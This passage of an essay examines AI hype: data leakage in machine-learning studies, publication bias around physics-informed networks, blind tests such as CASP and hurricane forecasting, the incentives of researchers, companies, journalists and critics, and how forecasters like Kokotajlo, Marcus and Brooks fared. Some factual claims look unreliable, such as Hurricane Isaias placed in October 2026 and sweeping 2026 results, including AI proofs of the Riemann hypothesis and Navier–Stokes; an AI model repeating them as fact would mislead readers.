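Kapoor and Narayanan also count as leakage some cases in which researchers test a model on an unrepresentative group of people. One autism study, for example, left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. They even include pneumonia detectors that developers test at one hospital and then describe as if they would work at any. Others would call this a failure to generalize and use "leakage" only when the model has access to the answers, but the test score is too high under either definition.

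Their survey collected 22 earlier reviews from 17 fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. These counts don't show what share of all papers is affected, because the list includes only fields in which somebody looked for errors and found them. The share also varied widely between reviews, with problems in 156 of 171 law papers in one and 3 of 15 medical papers in another. On the other hand, most reviewers read only the papers, not the code behind them, so they probably missed some errors.

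Good journals don't reliably catch data leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a cancer study published in Nature in 2020 that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leak.

### The civil war predictions

Kapoor and Narayanan examined one subject, civil war prediction, in detail. Political scientists had used logistic regression to explain past civil wars. This decades-old formula adds up weighted factors, such as a country's income, and turns the total into a probability. More recently the field turned to prediction, and several studies claimed that more complex machine learning models predicted wars far better than logistic regression did. Those models combined many small decision trees and were not deep networks, but deep networks can exploit the same kinds of leak.

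Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers. Fifteen focused on predicting civil war and tested the models on separate data, and 12 of those came with complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. The researchers found errors only in those four, all of which had appeared in leading journals.

The most interesting leak was in a study by David Muchlinski and colleagues. Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) report in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the work, that more than 95% of the values in the study's test data were missing. To fill the gaps, Muchlinski's team used a program that estimates missing values from patterns in the rest of the data. This is normal, but they ran the program on the training and test data together, including the column that recorded whether a war broke out. Suppose that wars are more common in poor countries.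 If a test country had a war but has no income figure, the program will tend to fill in a low income. The model then "predicts" the war from an income that the program guessed from the war.

Two other papers reused a dataset that Muchlinski's team had filled in, so they had the same kind of leak. One of them was written to criticize an earlier version of the Muchlinski study. In the last of the four papers, the models were given inputs from other datasets that recorded civil wars, and these inputs more or less contained the answer. Without them, none of the models did better than assuming that each country would be in the same state, at war or at peace, as the year before.

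After the corrections, the complex models had no advantage in three of the papers and almost none in the fourth. In that paper, their advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a measure of how reliably a model ranks wars above peace, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A careful reader could not have found any of the four errors from the text of the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by reading the code, which three of the 15 research teams had not fully shared.

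Apart from leakage, they also found that nine of the 12 papers did not indicate how uncertain their comparisons between models were. One of these papers tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's score of 0.85 was compatible with anything from 0.66, which is not much better than guessing, to 0.95.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Even if every published comparison were fair, readers would get a false impression if researchers published only the good ones. This is another case of survivor bias, which also makes Gartner's hype cycle look more reliable than it is. (Anyone who counts published successes as evidence about general AI has the same problem.)

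McGreivy learned this as a doctoral student at Princeton, as he explains in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*. In 2019 he tried the physics-informed neural network, or PINN, which had recently become popular. A PINN takes a place and a time as input and outputs, for example, the fluid's speed there. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce how much these outputs violate the equation being solved, so the network doesn't need solved examples.

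The article that introduced PINNs showed them working on several equations. When McGreivy replaced one of these with another extremely simple equation, from plasma physics, the result looked nothing like the exact solution. A lot of tuning eventually fixed this, but no amount of tuning helped with a slightly harder equation. A friend at another university had also failed to get good results. McGreivy presented his failure only on a poster at an obscure conference, so hardly anyone heard about it. The inventors of PINNs had noticed that settings that worked well for one equation could fail for another, but their article showed no failures. According to McGreivy, it took four years for anyone to publish a paper on how PINNs fail. That paper soon had almost a thousand citations, which suggests that many other people had run into the same trouble.

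McGreivy and Hakim later found statistical evidence beyond that one person's story. Among 232 articles whose abstracts reported results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. They also compared the 76 articles claiming to beat a standard solver with 60 articles about PINNs, which specialists know to be slower than standard solvers. In the first group, 80% of abstracts mentioned speed or the computation required, compared with 8% in the PINN group. Only seven of the 60 PINN articles compared PINNs with standard solvers on these measures anywhere in the text.

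The contrast between those two groups is partly a result of selection, because an article had to compare speed or the computation required to be included in the first group. The figure for PINNs is still striking on its own, since 53 of 60 articles didn't report how slow the method was, even though speed is the main reason to replace a solver with a network.

Journals and employers reward positive findings, and flawed results can also keep good ones out of print. Normal Tech's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, which reports on Kapoor and Narayanan's later work, mentions frustrated researchers who could not publish correct studies because their models didn't beat the inflated scores already in the literature. Researchers also tend to assume they made a mistake when a model does badly, and adjust it, but when it does surprisingly well, they may believe it has found a pattern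 that no human could see.

### Protein structures, judged blind

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape. Biologists want to know the shape because it helps explain what the protein does, but measuring it in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested programs that predict the shape from the sequence of molecules in the chain.

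The organizers post sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and teams predict the shapes. Assessors then compare the predictions with laboratory measurements when those become available (*Protein Structure Tokenization*, 2025). Teams can't train on the answers because they have no way to get them. They also can't choose proteins that suit their programs, and a weak baseline would not help them because every competitor gets the same proteins. In the 2020 round, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 easily beat the other teams. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

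McGreivy and Hakim recommend CASP as a model for their own field. They think a good challenge problem should be unsolved or very tedious to solve with existing methods, and should have a checkable answer that scientists in the field agree is worth having.

A DeepMind result without such a test fared much worse. In 2023 the company said it had discovered 2.2 million crystal structures, which would have been a huge increase in the number of known stable materials. McGreivy writes that materials scientists examined some of the compounds and suggested that the paper did not report any new materials. DeepMind has some of the best AI researchers in the world and produced both results, so talent doesn't explain the difference.

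AlphaFold has kept its lead in later tests, though it has clear limits. By the 2024 round of CASP, other teams were building on it. One used two versions of AlphaFold to generate more than a million candidate structures for 36 sets of proteins that bind together, according to *PSBench* (2025). The candidates varied considerably in quality, so a team still has to work out which to trust.

Very small proteins are harder to predict. *Methods for Secondary and Tertiary Structure Prediction of Microproteins* (2025) compares predictions for a few of them with laboratory measurements. AlphaFold's average error was 4.43 ångströms, about three times the length of a typical bond between carbon atoms, against 6.84 and 12.20 for two older programs. The measured shapes were already public, so this wasn't a blind test. AlphaFold also has trouble with proteins that have no single stable shape, and *Hallucinations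 in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) is about its errors on these. CASP results support claims only about the kinds of protein that CASP tests.

### Weather forecasts

Stephan Hoyer, who leads a team at Google Research, called McGreivy and Hakim's review "a nice summary of why I moved on" from solving equations to weather and climate. Networks did better there, even though conventional weather models also solve equations for the movement of a fluid, the atmosphere. In most of the articles on fluid equations, the solver's own output counted as the right answer. A network trained on that output can hardly be more accurate than the solver, so its advantage has to be speed. Weather forecasts are compared with the actual weather. Conventional models make errors in predicting it, partly because nobody can measure all of the air or divide it finely enough, so a network can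 be more accurate than they are as well as faster.

A live forecast is also a blind test. When a forecaster predicts where a hurricane will be in five days, the answer doesn't exist yet, so it can't leak. The baseline is strong because weather services have spent decades improving their models. Forecasters can also score every prediction, including the bad ones.

The US National Hurricane Center tested AI models with its partners before using them for operational decisions, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, found that a Google DeepMind model beat all the other computer models at predicting both the paths and the strength of storms over the whole 2025 Atlantic season (Freedman, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, 2025).

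A weak baseline can make even a strong result look more dramatic. Jacobs's *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (2025) reports preliminary figures in which the DeepMind model's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main American model. The comparison leaves out the European model, which has usually been about as good as the official forecasts or slightly better. DeepMind's model also beat the official forecasts and the blends of several models that forecasters use, which is more impressive than beating the American model.

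A DeepMind paper published in Nature in August 2026 found that the model's three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). This is the developer's own estimate, but the hurricane center trusted the model enough to add it to some of its blends that year. In October the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed to Louisiana. A single storm proves little, and in 2025 both the hurricane center and DeepMind had warned against judging the model by one. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry says that many other AI weather models are still unproven.

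Researchers still disagree about how well AI models forecast extreme weather, which is rare in the training data. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes the conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models were worse than a physics-based model at predicting record heat, cold and wind, while Olivetti and Messori had found them slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind.

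This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues tested models that give a single forecast. If a record is possible but unlikely, a model trained to keep its average error small will usually predict something milder. A probabilistic model produces many possible outcomes, so it can give the record a 10% chance. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with the leading European system, which also produces many forecasts. The AI models predicted extreme heat better in every region and at every forecast length tested, and they missed fewer records. The study covers only heat over land, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of record cold and wind.

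## Who produces AI hype, and why?

Scientists, companies that sell AI, investors and journalists all have reasons to make AI results sound impressive. Even critics of AI can gain by making it sound more powerful than it is. Researchers have measured how scientists' language has changed, but most claims about the other groups' incentives are arguments backed by examples.

### Researchers

Thais focuses mostly on researchers, because they design the systems, choose the tests and make the first claims. She describes a "novelty trap" in which funders have plenty of money for AI but expect quick results, so researchers benefit from exaggerating how new their work is and playing down worries about safety and reliability. Much of the money is private. Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and many leading academics take support from technology companies.

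She also blames the way researchers write. AlphaZero's developers, for example, described a "superhuman" program that worked "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had designed it. This complaint is only partly fair, because AlphaZero did play better than any human and learned without studying human games, which is roughly what "without human knowledge" meant. But a reader who doesn't know that could easily think the program worked everything out from nothing.

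Researchers don't always believe the grand visions they use. *Technology hypes* (Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, 2023) cites earlier research on scientists who readily rejected certain visions when among colleagues but still used them to win funding or political support.

### Promotional words in 17 million abstracts

The largest body of evidence is about vocabulary. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) analysed the abstracts of 17 million articles published from 2000 to 2024 in 23 fields. They calculated what percentage of each abstract's words were on a list of 139 promotional words, such as "novel", "unique" and "promising".

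The word list comes from medical research. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) studied 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found that 130 promotional adjectives became more common between 1985 and 2020.

Cunningham and his co-authors found that promotional language had increased in all 23 fields. Business articles used the most for much of the period, but computer science articles now use more. Even mathematicians use more of it than they used to, so the pressure to promote one's work can't be unique to AI.

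The increase sped up in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. To see whether AI tools were partly responsible, the researchers made another list, of 300 words that language models use much more than human authors do, such as "delve". In each of four fields, they compared the quarter of recent abstracts that used these words most with the quarter that used them least. Promotional words were about 30% more common in the first group. Language models may therefore be adding to the hype by putting promotional words into abstracts. But people who use these tools may also be more inclined to boast, and if a word like "groundbreaking" is on both lists, each use of it raises both counts.

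A more serious limitation is that the study counts words, not false claims. "Novel" is often accurate, and "robust" and "significant" have technical meanings in statistics. Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence for it, and nobody has checked 17 million abstracts against the evidence. Researchers can also mislead in plain language, for example by reporting a speed-up over a slow baseline. The choice of words is probably a smaller problem, since Cunningham and colleagues got very similar results with a different list. They also had to drop 44% of their initial records because these lacked a usable abstract or any references.

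Grant applications that use promotional language seem more likely to succeed. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024) covers more than 11,000 biomedical applications, both funded and rejected. After allowing for the applicants' earlier publications and grants, the researchers found that promotional language could raise the odds of funding by more than 50%. An application with a 20% chance of funding would then have a chance of about 27%.

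This doesn't prove that the wording itself won the funding. People with new ideas have better reason to call their ideas new, and earlier research found that grants described in more promotional terms were more innovative and led to more widely cited papers. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* describes two possibilities, that such language may help reviewers see an idea's potential or that it may mislead them. Either way, applicants who hear about the 50% figure have a reason to use more promotional language.

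### Why technologists misjudge other people's jobs

Self-interest doesn't explain all the exaggeration, because many technologists sincerely believe their forecasts. Hinton had nothing to sell to hospitals when he told people to stop training radiologists. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also ran the survey of data leakage, offer an explanation in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*

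They partly blame the field's history. Neural network researchers heard for decades that their method could never do certain things, and then used it to do many of them. When a social worker says that nobody can predict which families will get into trouble, these researchers may take this as one more uninformed objection they will soon overcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a "central dogma", the belief that solving a new learning problem requires only enough training examples. Technologists who believe this have little reason to ask how problems differ. They see a profession's experts as useful mainly for labelling data, and never learn what else those experts do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the inventor of the typewriter announcing that writers were obsolete.

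Machine learning had its greatest commercial success in showing advertisements and recommending products, where a bad guess does little harm. People who learned their trade there got used to calling a problem solved when the benchmark score was good. This habit adds to the hype, and it is a bad one in medicine and driving, where mistakes can injure people.

This explanation fits Hinton's mistake about radiologists very well, but Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on their own conversations with researchers and a few studies by others. Nobody seems to have tested whether deep learning researchers are more overconfident about other professions than, say, economists are.

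They also admit that the confidence has a basis. Deep learning is more general than earlier methods, and specialist knowledge has sometimes mattered less than the specialists thought, as in speech recognition and Go. The field has proved more doubters wrong since they wrote. Their claim in the same essay that discussion of AGI had "lost touch with reality" is much harder to defend after the autumn of 2026.

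### Companies and their investors

A company that exaggerates can gain customers, staff and investment. Thais gives several examples. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on the ImageNet benchmark to advertise better results, and Amazon misrepresented how police could use its face recognition software. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside audit found that the tool missed most cases, despite the claims made for it. These examples show that companies sometimes mislead people, but they don't show how often it happens.

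A company can also gain by describing its product better. Pollock and Williams, who study how businesses manage hype, discuss Juvo, a start-up that promised a digital financial identity to people poorly served by banks. The analyst firms that advise corporate buyers weren't interested. Juvo did much better once it called its product "financial identity as a service", which fitted the analysts' categories, and it later won a partnership with Mastercard.

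Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, have reasons to like enormous promises. Suppose an investor can put $1 million into a company with an even chance of doubling the money, or into one with a 1% chance of multiplying it by 1,000, and either returns nothing if it fails. The average return is $1 million from the first and $10 million from the second. An investor with enough money to make many such bets should choose the second, although it will probably fail. Founders therefore have a reason to describe their plans as potentially world-changing, even if the plans sound less plausible as a result. Once investors own a stake, they also benefit when other people believe the story, because the next buyers will pay more.

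Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) writes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that venture capitalists explicitly encourage founders to overpromise. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how common it is. It also shows how much money is involved. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, the largest single funding round ever for a private technology start-up.

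Companies also have reasons to avoid exaggerating. OpenAI's promises about GPT-5 made the launch look worse than the model deserved, and the company's false claim about the Erdős problems embarrassed it within days. Exaggeration hurts a company most when people will soon find out, so it is safer to exaggerate about things nobody can check for a long time.

### Why AGI is an unusual promise

Ford promised cars without steering wheels by 2021, and anyone could see that year that there weren't any. No one can check a promise of AGI this way if it has no definition and no date.

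Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype", meaning a long-running promise to transform civilization, set so far in an undefined future that people can hardly check it now. The paper identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise. Four are about AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

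Each uncertainty gives a promoter room to adjust a prediction. If a new model disappoints people, the promoter can push back the expected date of AGI or slightly change its definition. A promoter can also describe AGI as close enough to need money immediately but too distant for anyone to demand delivery. In September 2024, for instance, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, and nine thousand is almost 25.

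In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) make a more directly political argument. They call AGI a vague term for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say it helps executives avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money. In their view, people define AGI to suit their business, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. They also think the term leads people to assume that a program good at predicting words could fix homelessness or cure all diseases. They say promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project, and the US House of Representatives' vote for a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

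Both critiques are right that the word is hard to define, but they underrate the results, many of which other people can check. A computer can verify every line of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and meteorologists can compare DeepMind's hurricane forecasts with where the hurricanes went. Belsunces Gonçalves admits that ordinary AI hype has "tangible results" behind it, but adds that AGI gains credibility from them while remaining "almost entirely speculative". That was easier to say in 2025. OpenAI raised money explicitly for research toward AGI, and by the following year one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the money bought real progress, whatever one calls the goal.

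The deep hype argument also has a logical problem. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but elsewhere in the paper describes its feasibility as highly controversial. If AGI turns out to be feasible, many statements the paper treats as fictions were early forecasts, and some may have been good. It is also possible to check some claims about AGI. Hendrycks, Bengio and colleagues define AGI in a way that lets each model be scored, and in 2011 Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is now close.

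What survives is a narrower criticism that I think is correct in substance: the unchecked part is the jump from a result to AGI.

Lean can verify a mathematical proof but not Brockman's announcement of an "AGI era". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also doesn't show that AI can house homeless people, so Hanna and Bender are right to object when politicians treat success in mathematics as a promise of success in housing.

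The two critiques' claim that the term "AGI" serves people who are raising money is probably also true, but it is an interpretation of what executives have said. Neither critique measures how much money the term brings in. A study could estimate this by comparing similar companies that do and don't describe their goal as AGI. Even a large difference in funding wouldn't show that AGI was a myth, since a company that was close to building it would also tell investors.

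### Journalists

Journalists need readers, and a surprising story attracts more of them than a cautious one. Thais adds that many reporters lack the technical background to judge what researchers tell them, and that some researchers complain that the coverage leaves out nuances. Social media makes the problem worse because, according to Bareis and colleagues, the big platforms favour emotional and controversial posts over factual ones. So a post saying "AI ends the age of radiologists" will spread further than one saying "AI finds nodules on some lung scans".

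Journalists sometimes add the exaggeration themselves, as Life magazine's reporter did in 1970 with Shakey the robot, but often they just repeat what a scientist or a company has told them. They have more incentive to write dramatic stories than optimistic ones. After the launch of GPT-5, a story about the end of AI progress was as exciting as a story about AGI would have been a week earlier. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on examples and general research about social media. A better test would compare a large sample of news stories with the papers they describe and count how many of the stories exaggerate the papers' claims.

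### Critics

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued in 2021 that critics of technology often spread hype too. He called this "criti-hype", which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes as criticism that depends on and adds to the hype about the technology it attacks. For example, a critic who warns that an advertising company's software can control what people buy may be repeating the company's own sales pitch. Vinsel's example was Shoshana Zuboff's writing on "surveillance capitalism", which UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* also criticizes for repeating bold marketing claims uncritically.

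According to Bareis and colleagues, Vinsel thinks academics have turned this into a business model. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarizes a 2024 essay in which he returned to the subject, complaining that scholars who say they care about technology's harms often study the latest "emerging" products, which hardly anyone uses yet, and neglect the ones already hurting people.

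The mistake can affect laws. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives the example of emotion AI, software meant to detect what people feel. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, which would require the software to work extremely well. Campaigners later got lawmakers to pay more attention to the harm it was already doing. An employer who uses a faulty emotion detector to reject job applicants harms them because the software doesn't work.

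Vinsel's charge is a useful warning, but nobody has counted how many critics it fits, and it doesn't fit all of them. Hanna and Bender, for instance, say that AI does much less than its makers claim. They have a commercial interest too, since their article recommends their own book, *The AI Con*, but that doesn't refute their argument.

### Do warnings about AI risk spread hype?

Critics have made the same charge against people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 27,000 people signed it. UMBAU's article calls the letter criti-hype, because it made chatbots sound like the beginnings of a superintelligence and newspapers repeated its dramatic claims uncritically. The letter's description of AI systems as "becoming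 human-competitive at general tasks" was a stretch in 2023 but looks much more reasonable now, and the article's reply that ChatGPT was merely a text generator looks weaker.

Warning that its product might end the world can serve a company's interests, because the warning implies that the product is very powerful, which may attract investors. The suspicion that companies warn for this reason appears in the title of a Vice podcast episode with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Altman told the US Senate about the dangers of advanced AI in May 2023, and Belsunces Gonçalves points out that another of his ventures, Worldcoin, is marketed as financial and identity infrastructure for the age of AI. Altman can therefore profit both from advanced AI and from a proposed solution to the problems it creates.

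There are good reasons to doubt that warnings of existential risk are industry hype. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that such warnings had increased hype or investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings were spreading, but they think ChatGPT explains both. They also note that academics, politicians and many others without a technology executive's interests signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Executives in dangerous industries have usually played risks down, as tobacco companies did. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted people to fear AI.

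One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. The paper's argument about causes is also unproven. Finding no evidence that warnings attract investment doesn't show that they don't, and some investors may well have been impressed by them.

Experiments have tested a related worry, that frightening stories about the future distract people from present harms such as biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't show how such stories affect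 funding, regulation or institutional priorities. Thais believes that research on the safety of future AGI gets far more money than work on current harms, but these experiments can't settle whether one has taken money from the other. They also weren't designed to test Vinsel's charge, which would require asking whether the headlines made people overestimate what AI can do.

### What a motive can show

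Even a proven motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true. OpenAI had strong reasons to announce in October 2025 that its model had solved open mathematical problems, but Thomas Bloom showed that the announcement was false. It had the same reasons to announce the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, and that announcement was true. A check in Lean confirmed it.

The motives behind a claim matter more when nobody can check it. If a company says an unreleased model is astonishing, its word is most of the evidence, so it makes sense to discount the claim. Motives also affect which results people hear about, since a company can publish its best proofs and leave out the problems its model failed to solve.

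Warnings about catastrophe are hard to judge in the same way, because waiting to see whether they come true defeats their purpose. A 2023 editorial in Nature, to which *Big bang, low bar* responds, contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with serious discussion of "actual risks". But people disagree about whether the existential risks are actual, and calling them fearmongering doesn't settle the question. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. This is good evidence that he meant his warnings, but it doesn't show that they are correct, since he was also sincere in his mistaken prediction about radiologists.

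## Whose predictions have held up?

The best way to judge forecasters is to compare their predictions with what happened, because their sincerity or self-interest is not a reliable guide to their accuracy. A capability forecast is about what a system will be able to do, such as solve olympiad problems, while a deployment forecast is about how widely people will use it and with what results. Hinton's remark about radiologists conflated the two.

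The record partly supports the common view that enthusiasts have been right about capability and sceptics about deployment. But sceptics have also been right about what robots can't do yet, and chatbots spread faster than at least one well-known enthusiast expected.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for superforecasters and for experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants gave probabilities and tried to change one another's minds. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025.

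Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks. The superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the score that language models actually reached on MATH (competition problems), 7.2% to the one on MMLU and 20.1% to the one on QuALITY (questions about long passages). The experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Together with the gold medal, these outcomes would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if the four questions were independent. The real evidence is much weaker, because language models improving faster than expected probably explains all four outcomes. The experts were hardly enthusiasts, though, since they gave the gold medal only an 8.6% chance.

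The superforecasters came closer than the experts on green technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. These questions were not about AI, but the results fit the idea that specialists are too hopeful about how fast expensive machinery will spread.

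On the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur. Still, forecasters need to be compared with a strong baseline, as neural networks do, because someone who beats the public may be less accurate than a rule that extends the current trend.

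Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster who graded ten predictions in August had expected that AI would still be unable to play a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. Anthropic's Fable finished a Pokémon game in June, in about 50 hours.

### Kokotajlo's scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text well can become a chatbot. A chatbot can learn to write notes to itself before it answers, and several copies can then divide up a task and check each other's work. Kokotajlo called such groups "bureaucracies",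 and developers now call them agent frameworks. He expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) lists 35 predictions from the scenario's first three years, of which 19 were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. The exact score doesn't mean much, because the grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and some predictions were as vague as "the hype is building". But the predicted sequence from chatbots to agents was specific, and few people were predicting it in 2021.

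Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* went further, saying of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right." Its author, who worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario, immediately listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted, and an AI played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a high level in 2022, not 2025. The flood of AI propaganda he expected to help split the internet into separate political camps didn't materialize.

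Kokotajlo also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse, and he admits he overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He thought developers would turn language models into agents by training them on video games, but developers mostly used mathematics, coding and web research.

He was enthusiastic about AI's capabilities, but some of his predictions about its deployment were too cautious. He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he thinks the figure is already in the billions. He says he also predicted that there would be no self-driving cars, which Waymo has proved wrong.

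His sequel, *AI 2027*, predicts much faster change, and so far events have lagged behind it. According to figures discussed on the blog Second Thoughts in 2026, overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. AI companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction, but the boost AI gave to AI research was only 17% of the prediction. That last figure may be out of date. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) cites a November assessment by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself.

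### What Marcus predicted

Most people know Gary Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) by its title, but his claims were more careful. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and cited research in which larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Language models had been predicting text better as developers gave them more data and computing power, but Marcus warned that these "scaling laws" were observed regularities, not laws of nature, and might not last. He added that better word prediction was not the same as comprehension.

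His proposed remedy was a hybrid of deep learning and the older, rule-based manipulation of symbols, which he said "seems the best way forward". One of his examples was a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by about three to one.

Marcus gave no dates or probabilities, and named no result that would show he was wrong.

Two years later, in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus (2024) reviewed about 20 of the essay's statements. He marked most of them "still true" and none of them false, and concluded that the essay was "right on the money", though he would slightly soften the title. This grading was generous, because many of the statements described the AI of 2022 or the industry's habit of boasting and so weren't predictions. He also wrote that driverless cars still had no commercial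 rollout, which overlooked Waymo's service in Phoenix.

The title of Marcus's 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", has aged badly, since the field went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. However, Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, and that claim is still open under most definitions of AGI. The narrower claim that size alone would not be enough seems to have held up fairly well, because much of the later progress came from training models to reason at length and giving them tools, including symbolic ones such as Lean.

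Kokotajlo also expected developers to lose interest in simply making models bigger. But he thought that within a few years they would find another approach that worked, and he roughly described it. That made his forecast riskier and more useful than Marcus's.

### Brooks's dated forecasts

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the most thorough public record of any prominent sceptic. On January 1, 2018, he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He labelled each forecast "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. As dates pass, he marks each forecast as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

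In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his forecasts had held up pretty well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In July, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, graded seven more of them before their dates, which left 19 open. These are some of the most informative:

| Forecast made in 2018 | Date | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis, with some restrictions, in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo reached 10 cities in February 2026 |
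| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in November |
| A driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers something very like it, with remote helpers |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | No earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
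| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| Frequent, regular suborbital tourist flights | By 2026 | Both companies had paused flights |

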